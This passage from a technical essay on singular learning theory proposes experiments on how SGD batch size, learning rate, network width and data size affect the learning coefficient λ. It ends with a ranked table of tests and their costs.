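An experimenter could train 100 networks at each of several settings. Suppose Δλ is 2 and networks find each solution half the time with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. Raising the batch size to 128 and the learning rate to 0.04 keeps the ratio of batch size to learning rate the same, so the shares should not change. Raising only the batch size multiplies the odds by 16, so the low-λ solution should appear in 94% of runs. The theory of stochastic collapse predicts a change in the opposite direction.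 The standard error would be at most five percentage points, so the experiment could easily tell these predictions apart.

The two bracket rules in *Patterning* would be a suitable pair, once someone has checked how their coefficients differ on the original data. Modular addition provides another pair. According to *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, λ̂ grows about linearly with the modulus p in networks that generalize and roughly quadratically in networks that memorize. The gap in λ̂ therefore widens as p increases, which should strengthen the effect of S/η.

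The main confound is that training may stop before SGD reaches a steady state. Starting half the runs near each solution would reveal this, since at a steady state both halves should have the same share of runs at each solution. The solutions should also have similar sharpness, or a high learning rate may make one of them unstable. Finally, the labels need some noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) models SGD's noise as continuous and shows that the distribution of the weights shrinks to a single point if the labels have no noise. Adding label noise gives roughly the kind of distribution that the equal-noise model assumes.

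In the same study, SGD's noise changed how long each step of learning took, but the network still learned the strongest patterns first. The optimizer mattered much more in *Never Saddle*'s regression experiments. With L = 10, ordinary gradient descent stayed stuck near its starting point, while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient came close to the true solution. So the optimizer can decide the outcome, but a run that gets stuck has not reached a steady state and therefore does not test the formula for S/η.

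Deep linear networks might allow an exact calculation, since researchers can predict each step of their training. Levine asks whether some version of λ rises each time the loss drops. The usual definition does not work at the saddles where training pauses, because some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle. Levine mentions one candidate, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

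A short calculation rules this candidate out, so extending singular learning theory to these pauses will need a different quantity. Near a saddle, the weights with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space, so the volume around that surface shrinks no faster than ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, however many patterns the network has learned. In the chain with one hidden neuron and a nonzero target, the exponent even falls, from 1 at the saddle to 1/2 at the solution.

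### Varying width and data together

Singular learning theory predicts that, for a fixed network, λ̂ approaches a rational number as the amount of data grows. Vaintrob reports in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the mean-field free energy for modular addition corresponds to a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. λ̂ should then be proportional to the width, with a constant given by an integral that need not be rational.

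Growth with width is not enough to separate the two theories, because λ is also proportional to the width in networks with squaring neurons. A useful test needs a network whose λ grows more slowly than its width.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, provides one. It compares tanh networks that train all their weights with networks that keep the incoming weights at random values, as kernel theories assume. For one input, one output and a true output of zero, the coefficients are:

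| Hidden neurons | λ with fixed incoming weights | λ with all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 400 | 200 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

Training the incoming weights too doubles the number of adjustable weights but reduces the expected Bayesian error, by a factor of 100 in the widest network. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 neurons, λ is 500,000 with fixed incoming weights and at most 13,737 with all weights trained. Wide networks therefore do not necessarily lose the benefit of singularities, although these results assume far more examples than neurons.

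An experiment that compares singular learning theory with mean-field theory should use a target that requires the neurons to change during training. Suppose the data come from a tanh network with three neurons and one input. Each neuron that the target needs adds 1 to the learning coefficient λ. The remaining m neurons together add (m + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the largest integer whose square is at most m. A network with 23 neurons then has a λ of 47/9, or about 5.2, and one with 75 neurons has a λ of 123/17, or about 7.2. Between these widths λ grows by a factor of 1.4, while an estimate λ̂ proportional to width would grow by a factor of 3.3.

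The experimenter would estimate λ̂ at both widths over a wide range of n, then again while increasing n in proportion to the width. If λ̂ stayed proportional to the width at every practical value of n, the singular limit would be irrelevant in practice, though Watanabe's theorem would still hold. If λ̂ leveled off and grew by a factor of only about 1.4 from the smaller width to the larger, that would favor singular learning theory.

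Both outcomes may occur, at different amounts of data. Vaintrob says that the mean-field prediction holds, in an idealized setting, until n is exponentially large in the number of neurons, so the experiment should include very narrow networks. For inputs between −1 and 1, high powers of x also have no noticeable effect until n is very large (several hundred million for the x⁹ term of a tanh neuron). λ̂ may therefore level off below the exact value over a wide range of n, so the ratio of λ̂ between two widths is more informative than its value at either one. The scale of the output weights must follow the same rule at every width because it changes how much data the network needs to approach its limit.

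The theories can also be compared on test error. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in the mean-field setting, infinitely wide networks learn the same functions as networks whose width is only polynomial in the size of the problem. These are roughly the functions that a small circuit can compute. For a fixed small target, singular learning theory instead predicts an error of λ/n that keeps increasing slowly with width. Mean-field theory may also explain which algorithm a network learns. According to *Mean field sequence*, applying the theory to an infinitely wide network yields the known algorithm for modular addition without reverse-engineering a trained network.

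### Which tests to run first

The table ranks the tests by how much they would decide.

| Test | Question it would answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the optimizer | Does the posterior predict which solution SGD finds? | High |
| Varying width and data | Does the singular limit describe wide networks? | Highest |
| Degeneracy against curvature | Does λ add anything to flatness? | Lowest |
| Forecasting the switch | Does λ give the right amount of data in small Bayesian models? | Moderate |
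| Changing the weights but not the functions | Does anything matter besides the simplicity of the function? | Low |

Changing the optimizer comes first because the largest gap in the evidence is whether results about the Bayesian posterior carry over to networks trained with SGD. Training Lakkapragada's 500 small networks and estimating their λ̂ took more than seven days of computing on ordinary processors. At that rate, twelve settings with 100 runs each would take about 17 days, and several machines could share the work. Varying width and data would take more computing because every combination of the two needs long, accurate sampling runs.

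The six-weight tanh network is still a sensible starting point, because it takes very little compute and has two kinds of solution with the same outputs, known values of λ and different Hessians. Training it with different batch sizes and learning rates would test λ against both flatness and SGD's own bias in a single experiment.
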